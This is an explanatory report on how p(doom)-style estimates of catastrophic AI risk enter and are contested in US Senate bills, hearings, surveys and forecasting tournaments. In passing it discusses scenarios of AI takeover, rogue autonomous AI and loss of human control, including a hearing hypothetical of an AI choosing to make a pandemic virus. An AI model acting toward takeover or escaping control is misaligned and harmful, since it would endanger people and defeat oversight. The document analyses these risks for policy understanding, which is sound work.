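# How legislators receive, cite and contest single-number estimates of catastrophic AI risk

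## What single-number AI risk estimates are and how they enter the legislative record

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill to halt the construction of data centers for AI. Its opening list of reasons includes Geoffrey Hinton's remark that AI has a "10 to 20 percent chance" of wiping out humanity. Hinton is a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI. The bill gives no time frame for his estimate and no account of how he arrived at it.

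Hinton's figure is a single-number estimate, which states a risk as one probability or a short range without giving the distribution or reasoning behind it. People can give the same percentage while holding quite different beliefs. Researchers and company heads often describe the danger of advanced AI this way, and legislators encounter their estimates in hearings, briefings, staff papers, news stories and each other's speeches. These sources differ a good deal in who wrote them, whether anyone checked them, and what legal force they have.

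### The term p(doom)

AI researchers call a single-number estimate of catastrophic AI risk p(doom), after the statistical notation for the probability of an event. It usually means a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, though people differ on which outcomes they count.

The term "p(doom)" apparently dates from May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, a discussion forum for people interested in reasoning with probabilities. Tyler, a skeptic, wanted to know why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and he suspected that frightening numbers were a good way to get attention. He used "doom" to mean the end of the world from any cause, not just AI. For more than a decade afterward, AI researchers and forum regulars used the term as shorthand, and partly as a dark joke. It reached the newspapers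 in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and other prominent scientists began to warn the public about AI.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a primer for general readers, describes p(doom) as a "best guess" and says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Hinton would probably agree, since he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess." Listeners can still learn something from a guess about what a knowledgeable person believes, provided they know what the guess is about.

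### What a bare figure leaves out

A listener can't interpret a risk estimate of "10 percent" without also knowing which event it refers to, by what date, under what conditions, whose judgment it is, and what question it answers.

People who give a single number for AI risk don't always mean the same event. Axios notes that some mean the death of every human being, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. A reader's comment on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) gives an example of how this can mislead. Alice and Bob both think AI will very likely take power away from humanity, and neither is especially worried that it will kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of power as doom and gives 90%, while Bob takes doom to mean extinction and gives 5%. They appear to disagree completely, and Alice goes away with the wrong idea of what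 Bob believes.

Real estimates also vary with the definition of doom. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI models on human feedback, gave a 22% probability of an AI takeover. He gave a 20% probability that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI being built, and a 46% probability that humanity would somehow have irreversibly ruined its future in that time. A speechwriter could call any of these Christiano's p(doom). Commenters on another essay, *Taboo P(doom)*, noted that the phrase can also suggest the probability that disaster is already inevitable. Legislation could lower the probability of a disaster only if it can still be averted.

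The horizon is the period within which the event must happen for the estimate to come true. King found people using p(doom) for the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years and also for the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years. He noted that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently sets no limit at all. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose the risk is the same every year, and call it r. The chance of getting through n years is then (1 − r)ⁿ, so a total risk p over n years corresponds to a yearly risk of

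r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

A 10% risk over ten years implies a yearly risk ten times higher than a 10% risk over a hundred years, about 1.05% compared with 0.105%. Over a six-year Senate term, a speaker who means ten years is describing a risk of about 6.1%, and one who means a hundred years a risk of about 0.63%. If the higher yearly rate continued for a century, the total risk would be 65%.

Comparisons between published figures can mislead when the figures cover different periods. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a mean estimate of 14.4% for the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within the next 100 years. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly over 100 years, the survey figure comes to about 0.16% a year, less than a sixth of the yearly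 risk implied by Hubinger's figure, although the survey figure looks more alarming.

The assumption of a constant yearly risk is only a device for comparing estimates, and few people who worry about AI hold it. Many expect the danger to cluster around the arrival of systems more capable than people. Christiano placed nearly all of his takeover probability within ten years of powerful AI being built, so his horizon starts on an unknown date. Converting an estimate like his into a constant yearly rate from today misrepresents when the danger is expected, and listeners who hear the estimate without its horizon cannot notice the error.

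Estimates also rest on conditions. Some speakers give the probability of disaster if somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system roughly as capable as people across most mental work, or superintelligence, meaning one far more capable. Others fold in the chance that nobody builds such a thing. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* proposed splitting the number in two for this reason. If disaster requires AGI, then

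p(doom) = p(AGI) × p(doom | AGI),

where the last term is the probability of doom given that AGI arrives. A person who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within the horizon and a 20% chance of ending in disaster gets 10%. So does a person who thinks AGI has only a 12.5% chance of arriving but an 80% chance of ending in disaster. These two would probably want rather different laws.

The assumption that matters most to a legislator may be what governments will do. Christiano put the chance of a takeover by human-built AI systems at 15%, taking into account the efforts he expected people to make to prevent one. Asked about a world with no such efforts, he said something more like 50%, but warned that "no effort" is hard to define. A senator who takes 15% to be the risk if Congress does nothing understates Christiano's view by a factor of more than three. Likewise, a low estimate from someone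 who expects strict regulation is not an argument against regulating.

The number depends largely on which expert is chosen. Axios collected estimates ranging from 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to the view of Yann LeCun, a founder of modern AI, that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust." Even one expert can hold two figures. Hinton has said that his own impression is above 50%, but that he arrives at 10 to 20% after allowing for the views of others.

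Elicitation is the procedure used to get a probability from a person, including the wording of the question. It is the element most easily lost when an estimate is quoted. An interviewer who asks "What's your p(doom)?" leaves the speaker to choose the event and the time horizon, whereas a survey can specify both in the question. The answer is also not very stable. Christiano wrote that he might say 33% one day, 50% on another and 66% on a third, usually without having learned anything new in between.

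### How a figure reaches lawmakers

The legislative record is a legislature's official collection of testimony, transcripts, speeches, reports and bill texts. A number can enter it at several points, and can influence legislators without entering it.

An estimate is most likely to appear with its conditions in a witness's written testimony. Witnesses submit their own statements, and committees seldom limit the length, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Senate rules generally require the statement at least a day before the hearing, and individual committees usually ask for it 24 to 72 hours ahead. Committee staff may then summarize the statement for the press and public, and the witness normally delivers only a short version aloud. These shorter versions may well leave out the estimate's time horizon and definitions.

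Staff also shape much of what senators say. A hearing checklist from the Congressional Research Service (2026) includes selecting witnesses with committee leaders and preparing senators' opening statements. Staff sometimes meet witnesses beforehand to answer questions and review procedure, according to a companion guide from the Congressional Research Service (2026), and they often draft the senators' questions. When a senator quotes a percentage at a witness, a staff member may have chosen both the expert and the wording. Some committees allow each senator five minutes per witness in the first round, which leaves little time to establish what a probability is conditional on. Senators can send further questions in writing after the hearing, and committees may print the answers with it. These written questions are probably a legislator's best opportunity to find out what time period an estimate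 covers.

Most Senate committees rarely put witnesses under oath at hearings on legislation, so perjury, which requires an oath, seldom applies there. Sworn testimony is more common at investigative and confirmation hearings. The general false-statement law, section 1001 of the federal criminal code, needs no oath and carries up to five years in prison. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* explains that in the legislative branch this law covers administrative matters and the investigations and reviews that committees conduct. Whether it applies to a hearing on a bill may therefore depend on whether the hearing counts as one of these.

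Even where the law applies, it offers little protection against a bad estimate. The government must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false and meant to deceive. A witness who says "I think the chance is 15%" speaks falsely only if he thinks something else, so the government can prosecute only insincere estimates. The courts have also ruled out convictions for answers to fundamentally ambiguous questions, and a question about p(doom) with no specified event or date might well qualify. In practice, a witness's number is challenged only if another witness or a senator questions it.

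The vast majority of Senate hearings are open, but a committee can vote to close one for reasons set out in the rules (Congressional Research Service, 2004). The committee must still keep a transcript or recording of a closed meeting unless a majority votes otherwise, but it need not post it online. These rules don't apply when a researcher or a company informally briefs a senator's office, because that is not a committee meeting. Other gaps in the record are less deliberate. Subcommittees often debate and amend bills at length, but the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislative History* cautions that transcripts of those debates are not usually made or widely available. An estimate could persuade people at any of these stages without leaving a record that outsiders can find.

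Staff analyses come in two main kinds. The Congressional Research Service writes nonbinding background reports for members of both parties. Committees issue their own reports on bills, written largely by staff, and these carry more legal weight because some judges use them to interpret unclear statutes. Other judges refuse to do so because Congress voted on the statute, not the report.

Floor speeches are much the same. A member, often using a text supplied by staff, can quote any number without taking an oath or giving a source, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits and prosecution over what they say on the floor. The speech goes into the Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings, as evidence of what one member said.

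Many of these figures probably first reach legislative offices through the press, which has no official standing and tends to drop the conditions attached to them. In 2023 Christiano said on a podcast that there was maybe a "50/50 chance of doom shortly after" AI reaches human level, and he also mentioned a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover. The headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity* gave a 50% chance without the condition, which appeared in the article itself. Such a story can still enter the official record, because committees may print letters, research and other materials alongside testimony. Printing an article there does not mean that anyone has verified it.

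### Findings and operative provisions

The Hinton quotation entered the record differently, in the findings of a U.S. Senate bill (section 2). Findings are statements of fact or opinion at the start of a bill that give reasons for it and normally create no duties. Operative provisions create duties, bans, powers or penalties. In this bill they are sections 3 and 4, which would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers and restrict exports of computing hardware. Neither section contains a probability, so changing "10 to 20 percent" in the quotation to 1% or 60% would not change the rules for builders or exporters.

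In *Enacted Legislative Findings and Purposes* (2019), the law professor Jarrod Shobe searched almost thirty years of federal statutes and found that most significant bills contain findings or statements of purpose. Political staff write these in plain language, whereas the nonpartisan lawyers in the Offices of Legislative Counsel often draft the technical provisions. Those lawyers advise against findings and prefer to put such material in committee reports. Congress keeps including findings, and Shobe suspects they are the part of a bill that members are most likely to read. Legislative Counsel does see them. Its stamped draft of the U.S. Senate bill, from the evening before introduction, already contains the Hinton passage.

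The passage begins with "Congress finds that," but one senator can introduce a bill, so the phrase appears before Congress has voted on anything. A bill has no legal effect until it becomes law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation*. Congress would also be finding only that experts have warned of catastrophe and that Hinton stated a belief, which would be true whatever the real risk is. Chris Micheli (2026), in *Making Findings and Declarations Stronger*, a commentary on California bills, argues that findings should rest on fact and not be mere opinion. A quoted probability involves both, since it is a fact that the expert said it but an opinion that he was right.

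If the bill were enacted, the finding would be law, and both houses would have voted for it along with the rest of the bill. Shobe argues that courts should give findings the same weight as any other enacted words, but he reports that judges seldom cite them and often treat them as no better than a committee report. One exception is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court relied on findings when it decided whether a statute prohibited certain help to listed terrorist organizations.

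The Hinton finding might matter in a similar way. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws ensuring, among other things, that AI products do not threaten "the future of humanity." A court interpreting this phrase could look to section 2 and conclude that the drafters had extinction in mind, but section 2 does not indicate how small a chance of extinction is acceptable. The court might also have trouble finding the passage, because the office that compiles the US Code usually moves findings into the notes and sometimes leaves them out.

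## Where the figures come from: surveys, forecasting tournaments and personal estimates

The percentages that lawmakers hear mostly come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments, or interviews with well-known scientists and executives. Organizers publish the survey and tournament questions, so anyone can look up what a percentage refers to. Hinton's 10 to 20%, by contrast, comes from interviews and conference talks.

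### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2016 survey targeted 1,634 people who had published at a leading machine learning conference, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on how AI might cause extinction. People usually quote the 2023 survey. The 2024 results were still unpublished in October 2025.

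For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed people who had published in any of six leading AI venues in 2022. In October 2023 they emailed everyone they could find in that group, a total of 18,459 working addresses. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people did, about 15%. Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

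| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Humans are unable to control advanced AI, and this causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

With the 100-year wording, the mean is nearly three times the median because a few people answer 70% or more, and nobody can answer below 0% to offset them. These high answers raise the mean a lot but barely affect the median. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 70%, their median would be 5% and their mean 14.4%, just as in the survey. Changing the 70% answer to 20% would lower the mean to 9.4% and leave the median at 5%. The real answers were about as scattered as these. In *Large language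 models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) re-examined the data for the wording without a time limit and found that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

The median means only that about half of the respondents answered 5% or less and about half answered 5% or more. Some news stories reported it as "a 5% chance" of extinction, according to scientists, which makes it sound as though researchers had measured a risk and agreed on the result. This wording also leaves out disempowerment, which a respondent could have had in mind without expecting anyone to die. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, makes the same omission when it presents the mean, 14.4%, as an estimate of "extinction risk."

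Grace and colleagues also found that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on which of the three questions they had received. Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question, which asked them to assume that somebody will build "high-level machine intelligence," meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity. For "extremely bad" effects, with human extinction as the example, the median was again 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, uses the 38% figure.

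An advocate can therefore quote the median of 5%, the mean of 14.4% or "more than a third of researchers" from the same survey without misreporting it. The mean suits a reader who trusts all respondents equally, since it gives full weight to an answer of 70%. A reader who suspects that the extreme answers are mostly careless would do better with the median.

People asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher probabilities, on average, than people asked about extinction from AI advances in general. These results are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them combined. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. The smaller 2022 survey had the same pattern, with means of 20.5% for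 loss of control and 15.7% for AI advances in general. A disaster is probably easier to imagine when the question includes a mechanism.

The broader question assumes that very capable machines will exist, which should raise the estimated risk unless much of the danger comes from weaker systems. But its mean was lower, perhaps because respondents had to fit the good and bad outcomes into the same 100%. Adding the 100-year limit left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Either most respondents think any such disaster would come within a century, or they paid little attention to the time limit.

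### Objections to the surveys

Scientific American published a critical article about the 2023 survey in January 2024. In it, critics complained that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about extinction, and that the survey assumed somebody would build high-level machine intelligence, which not every AI researcher expects or is working toward. Other critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond, or that AI Impacts had an incentive to please funders who care about AI risk.

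Grace replied to her critics in general in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. On the framing, she pointed out that half the respondents answered questions about everyday problems, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. On who took part, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress," and about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been the least worried, the median would still have been 5%. Grace also saw little reason to please funders, since money for this kind of work had been easy to find.

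Her best evidence concerns people with no stake in the subject. Only about 10% of respondents said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, and those who had given the matter little or very little thought also gave a median estimate of 5%. Activists seem unlikely to have produced that result.

The meaning of such an answer is less clear. These respondents could choose "I can't remember thinking about this," and a probability from someone who chose that option may mean little more than that the risk is small but not zero. People who say 5% for this reason might have said 0.1% if the question had suggested lower numbers. Grace and colleagues describe an extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Those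 who first saw example odds for rare events gave much lower estimates. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway. Those who had thought more about the risks also tended to give higher estimates, which suggests that reflection alone wouldn't make the estimates fall sharply.

Still, wording had a large effect on AI researchers' answers elsewhere in the survey. When Grace's team asked when machines would outperform humans at every task, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. When they asked about every occupation, it reached 50% in 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace treats the risk figures as rough estimates too, but argues that they are good enough to refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried.

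A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers with an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", rather than asking for probabilities. It reported the results in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered the title's question with "Our survey suggests not." According to AI Impacts, only 4% of the people the team contacted responded, so the sample may be less representative than Grace's, though it is larger.

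The two surveys don't really conflict. A researcher can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. In Grace's own survey, 86% of those asked thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Legislators need a survey like hers to learn how likely researchers think extinction is, but an open question would better show what researchers most want governments to deal with.

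### Newer surveys and panels

Several smaller surveys appeared in 2025 and 2026, and the choice of respondents explains much of the difference between them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard. Before the event, the organizers asked almost the same question Grace had asked researchers. The median answer fell between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably accounts for most of the gap between their answers and the researchers'. The organizers had also added a condition about AI development continuing "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of letting people write in a number. AI had also advanced between the two surveys, so the comparison can't show how much each difference mattered.

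*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports on a survey emailed to 1,090 experts, about a tenth of whom replied. Many respondents were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the central ideas of AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. Skeptics might worry more if they read more about AI safety, or people who are already worried might be more likely to read about it. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

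The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security specialists for *AI and the Future of National Security*, with support from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. In the results, which the think tank announced in 2026 in *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for pushing to maintain U.S. leadership in AI. The 61% is the share of respondents whose estimate reached their own threshold, not a p(doom). It includes anyone who sees a 2% risk and would tolerate 1%, as well as anyone who sees 40% and would tolerate 30%. But policymakers have to compare the risk with some tolerable level anyway, and few other surveys ask respondents to do so.

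*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the participating AI researchers in the latest survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This result is even further from a probability estimate, because respondents could hold that view at almost any level of p(doom), depending on what they think would be lost in a slowdown.

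### Forecasting tournaments

Grace's respondents know about AI but have no special record as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to combine subject knowledge with forecasting skill in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 89 experts, mostly specialists in particular dangers such as AI or nuclear war, and 80 "superforecasters," people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute described both groups as having "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future."

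The experts and superforecasters worked in teams, explained their reasoning to each other and competed for money, but they did not reach similar predictions. The plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to bring their predictions together, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the results. The median expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Individual answers were much further apart. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, one participant in twenty put the risk below one in a million, and one in twenty put it at 37% or more.

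Prizes for accuracy are of limited help with extinction forecasts, because no one could be paid if extinction happened. The tournament also included shorter-term questions, 38 of which had been resolved by mid-2025. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute reported that experts and superforecasters had been equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later occurred, while experts had given 24.6%. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate somewhat less, to the extent that it relied on slow progress. It doesn't vindicate the experts' 3% estimate, because AI can advance quickly without causing extinction.

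In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute then brought together a smaller group, 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, to find out why they disagreed. According to the institute's summary, the concerned participants, all experts in a relevant field, gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much toward the other. The journal article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) describes the project.

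The institute picked people who disagreed strongly, so these two figures don't show what experts and superforecasters think in general. They are more useful as evidence of how hard it is to change minds on this question. Weeks of organized argument between well-informed people barely narrowed the gap, so a few minutes of questions at a hearing are unlikely to settle which witness has the better estimate.

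The gap also depends on the date. Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on both projects, discussed them with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Its *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) concludes from the conversation that even some skeptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Their low figures for 2100 partly reflect doubt that a catastrophe will come so soon, but can make them seem to dismiss the danger altogether.

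### Personal estimates

Hinton was at first reluctant to give a number. When an interviewer asked him for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he joked that it was somewhere between 0 and 100%. According to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, he would say only that it was "not inconceivable." He added that he was worried about a political system that needs everybody to be sensible.

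By 2024 Hinton was giving an estimate of 10 to 20%, having lowered his own figure of more than 50% to allow for other people's views. This is a reasonable way to treat disagreement among informed people, though he offered no formula. If his own estimate were 50% and everyone else's were 5%, like the median researcher's, an answer of 15% would give his own view a little over a fifth of the weight. The 10 to 20% is therefore closer to Hinton's summary of a debate than to his personal judgment, even if a senator quotes it as the latter.

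The event Hinton assigns a probability to has also changed. In a 2025 interview with CBS, TechSpot reported, he gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI would eventually take control away from humans and said that he agreed with Elon Musk. Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity* reports that he gave the same range for AI wiping out humanity at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of another appearance, reports his estimate as a 20% chance of "catastrophic outcomes within 20 years." AI could take control and leave people alive, so a takeover should be more likely than extinction by takeover, unless Hinton thinks a takeover would almost inevitably lead to extinction. He may be using one range for any very bad outcome and describing that outcome differently each time.

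Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has been vaguer about the event. He once gave a 10 to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human ..." a phrase quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In 2025 he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly," and said he disliked the term p(doom). Neither description requires human extinction, and a lasting dictatorship or a war that most people survived might qualify under both. The change from a range to its upper end could reflect greater worry, or only a looser description of the outcome.

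Yoshua Bengio, like Hinton, has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. In 2023 he spoke of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic." His wording is close to Amodei's, and he also gave no date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, at 10 to 30%, but doesn't include the question he was answering. He has called AI a risk to the existence of civilization, which is again broader than extinction.

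The same list gives Yann LeCun's figure as less than 0.01%, with no quotation. Axios reported his comparison with a nuclear holocaust, but it contains no percentage, and deriving one would require a probability for nuclear war. LeCun plainly thinks the risk is tiny, but the size of his estimate is much less certain than two decimal places suggest.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists all these people's estimates in one column and warns that their definitions of doom differ. The column also contains Christiano's 46%, which covers more than extinction. Amodei's and Bengio's estimates are the closest match among the five, because both describe a catastrophe without saying how many people survive it. Hinton's statement at Ai4 names extinction but gives no date. Evan Hubinger's more recent estimate, reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026),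 is unusual in specifying both extinction and a date. Averaging the column would combine probabilities of different events over different periods, so the result wouldn't be the probability of any one event.

The figures aren't independent. Hinton says he adjusts his estimate to fit the opinions of people he knows, and he cited Musk when he gave it. If a speechwriter lists Hinton, Bengio and Musk as three experts who all say roughly 10 to 20%, part of that agreement comes from Hinton having listened to the others. The agreement is still some evidence, but weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be.

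In November 2026 Kauk put the survey question, without a time limit, to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0 to 70%. More expensive models tended to give higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Of the models' explanations, 18% included references to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating what humans have written. A legislative aide who checks Hinton's number by asking several chatbots will therefore probably get similar figures.

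## Congress hears the first figures, 2023

At two public hearings in 2023, senators and witnesses discussed AI's threat to humanity mainly in terms of fears, analogies and dates. That December, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked a group of experts for probabilities at a closed meeting.

### The May hearing

On May 16, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Its chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, brought up extinction himself. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records him quoting Altman as having called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, said that job losses were his own biggest nightmare, and asked what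 Altman's was.

Altman said he expected AI to automate some jobs entirely and to create better ones. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI who was testifying beside him, told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what was. Blumenthal let Altman respond, and Altman said his company had tried to be very clear about the magnitude of the risks. When Yoshua Bengio testified to the same subcommittee in July, he recalled Altman's warning there that if the technology went wrong, it could go "terribly wrong." That warning described the severity of the outcome without estimating its likelihood.

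The remark Blumenthal quoted doesn't give a probability of extinction either. "Probably" applies to AI's place in a ranking of threats, and a person could rank AI above nuclear war and pandemics while thinking humanity will very likely survive all three. Blumenthal could have asked a follow-up question to establish what Altman believed, but he offered a milder interpretation, which Altman accepted.

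Other senators were blunter but no more precise. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. He said nobody in the room knew, because the answer was partly up to Congress and the American people. HealthExec's *Heard on Capitol Hill* quotes John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, offering the hypothesis that there is "likely a berserk wing" of the AI community that could use the technology to "kill all of us." His "likely" refers to whether such people exist, not to their chance of success.

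### The July hearing

On July 25 Bengio, Dario Amodei and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified under oath before the subcommittee. Nobody asked them for a probability of extinction, and none of them offered one.

Blumenthal raised extinction again, before any witness had spoken. He had read their prepared statements, including *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, which warned of "potential catastrophic risks to humanity, up to and including human extinction." Blumenthal called their views of the dangers "objective" and "fact-based." In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's second *Oversight of A.I.* volume (2024), only he uses the word "extinction." Amodei said that autonomous models might threaten humanity, but that he would spend his few minutes on nearer risks, above all the use of AI to make biological weapons. Bengio spoke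 of "rogue AI," and Russell of machines taking control.

The witnesses were much more willing to give dates. Bengio opened his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) by explaining that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates of when AI would match people's broad mental abilities. The dates mentioned at the hearing referred to several different events.

| Event | Speaker | Expected timing |
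|---|---|---|
| AI can supply all the missing steps for large-scale biological attacks | Amodei | 2 to 3 years, as a "substantial risk" |
| Risks from truly autonomous AI | Amodei | More than 2 to 3 years, but perhaps not much more |
| Human-level AI | Bengio | A few years to a few decades |
| Superhuman AI | Blumenthal, summarizing the witnesses | "perhaps just a couple of years" |

Blumenthal said he thought all three witnesses agreed with his summary, but none of them had said that. He seems to have applied Amodei's date for biological weapons to a more advanced kind of AI. He associated superhuman AI with a system that decided on its own to create a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply. Bengio replied that the timeline was very uncertain and could be a couple of decades, and Blumenthal didn't return to the point.

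A forecast of when AI might be capable of causing a disaster doesn't show how likely the disaster is. Someone who expects human-level AI in five years may think it almost certainly safe, while someone who expects it in thirty may think it will probably kill everyone. Dates do help with planning, because they can give legislators a deadline, which a probability of extinction with no time horizon can't. Amodei pointed out that moving chip factories to the United States might take five to seven years, and he expected some of the dangers to arrive sooner. He urged Congress to have restraints in place by 2025 or 2026.

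Bengio came closest to giving a probability. He said that, by his calculations, the right regulation could reduce the probability of a rogue AI appearing by "maybe a factor of 100." He didn't give the starting probability, and nobody asked for it. Cutting a 20% risk to 0.2% would remove almost 20 percentage points of risk, and would justify far more expense than cutting a 1% risk to 0.01%, which would remove about one. The senators also didn't ask to see the calculations, although a hundredfold reduction is a very strong claim for laws that nobody had yet written. Bengio cautioned that some risk would remain, especially from people who ignore the rules.

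Russell instead cited limits on acceptable risk from nuclear regulation. He believed regulators had originally required designers to show that a reactor would have a major core accident no more than once in 10,000 years. The standard later became a million years, and then 10 million. The original limit amounts to a yearly risk of 0.01%. A 10% risk of extinction over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year, which is about a hundred times the original limit and a hundred thousand times the 10-million-year standard. The comparison is loose because the nuclear limits apply to each reactor, but a reactor accident would also kill far fewer people. Russell argued that engineers could meet such standards because they understood their materials and designs, and that AI researchers were only beginning to develop a similar understanding.

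He did give a number for AI's benefits, telling the senators that he had estimated the cash value of human-level AI to be at least $14 quadrillion.

Hawley also asked for numbers, but about other things. He pressed Amodei on how much of Anthropic Google owned, and Amodei guessed "low double digits." He also asked for a "back-of-the-envelope forecast" of what would happen to AI production if China conquered Taiwan, where factories make many of the chips. So Hawley didn't object to rough estimates, but he was more worried about power than extinction, and described the "true nightmare" as a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI. Blumenthal took the danger of uncontrolled AI more seriously, and concluded that Congress should create an agency to research countermeasures and license risky AI development. But he also wanted the agency to deal with election disinformation and other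 present harms, so his case for it didn't depend on any particular probability of extinction.

### Schumer asks for p(doom)

Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings weren't enough for AI, so in the fall of 2023 he and Senators Mike Rounds (R), Todd Young (R) and Martin Heinrich (D) held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" (Axios, 2023). The eighth, on December 6, dealt with "doomsday scenarios." *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists seventeen participants, including Bengio, Russell, a co-founder of Anthropic, OpenAI's head of preparedness, investors, and representatives of labor and civil society. Only two other senators, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, attended any part of that forum, though congressional staff helped make the room more crowded than usual.

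The hosts asked participants for statements of up to five pages beforehand, according to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023). *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, lists statements from fifteen of the seventeen participants. To learn what was said in the discussion, outsiders have to rely on what people told reporters afterward.

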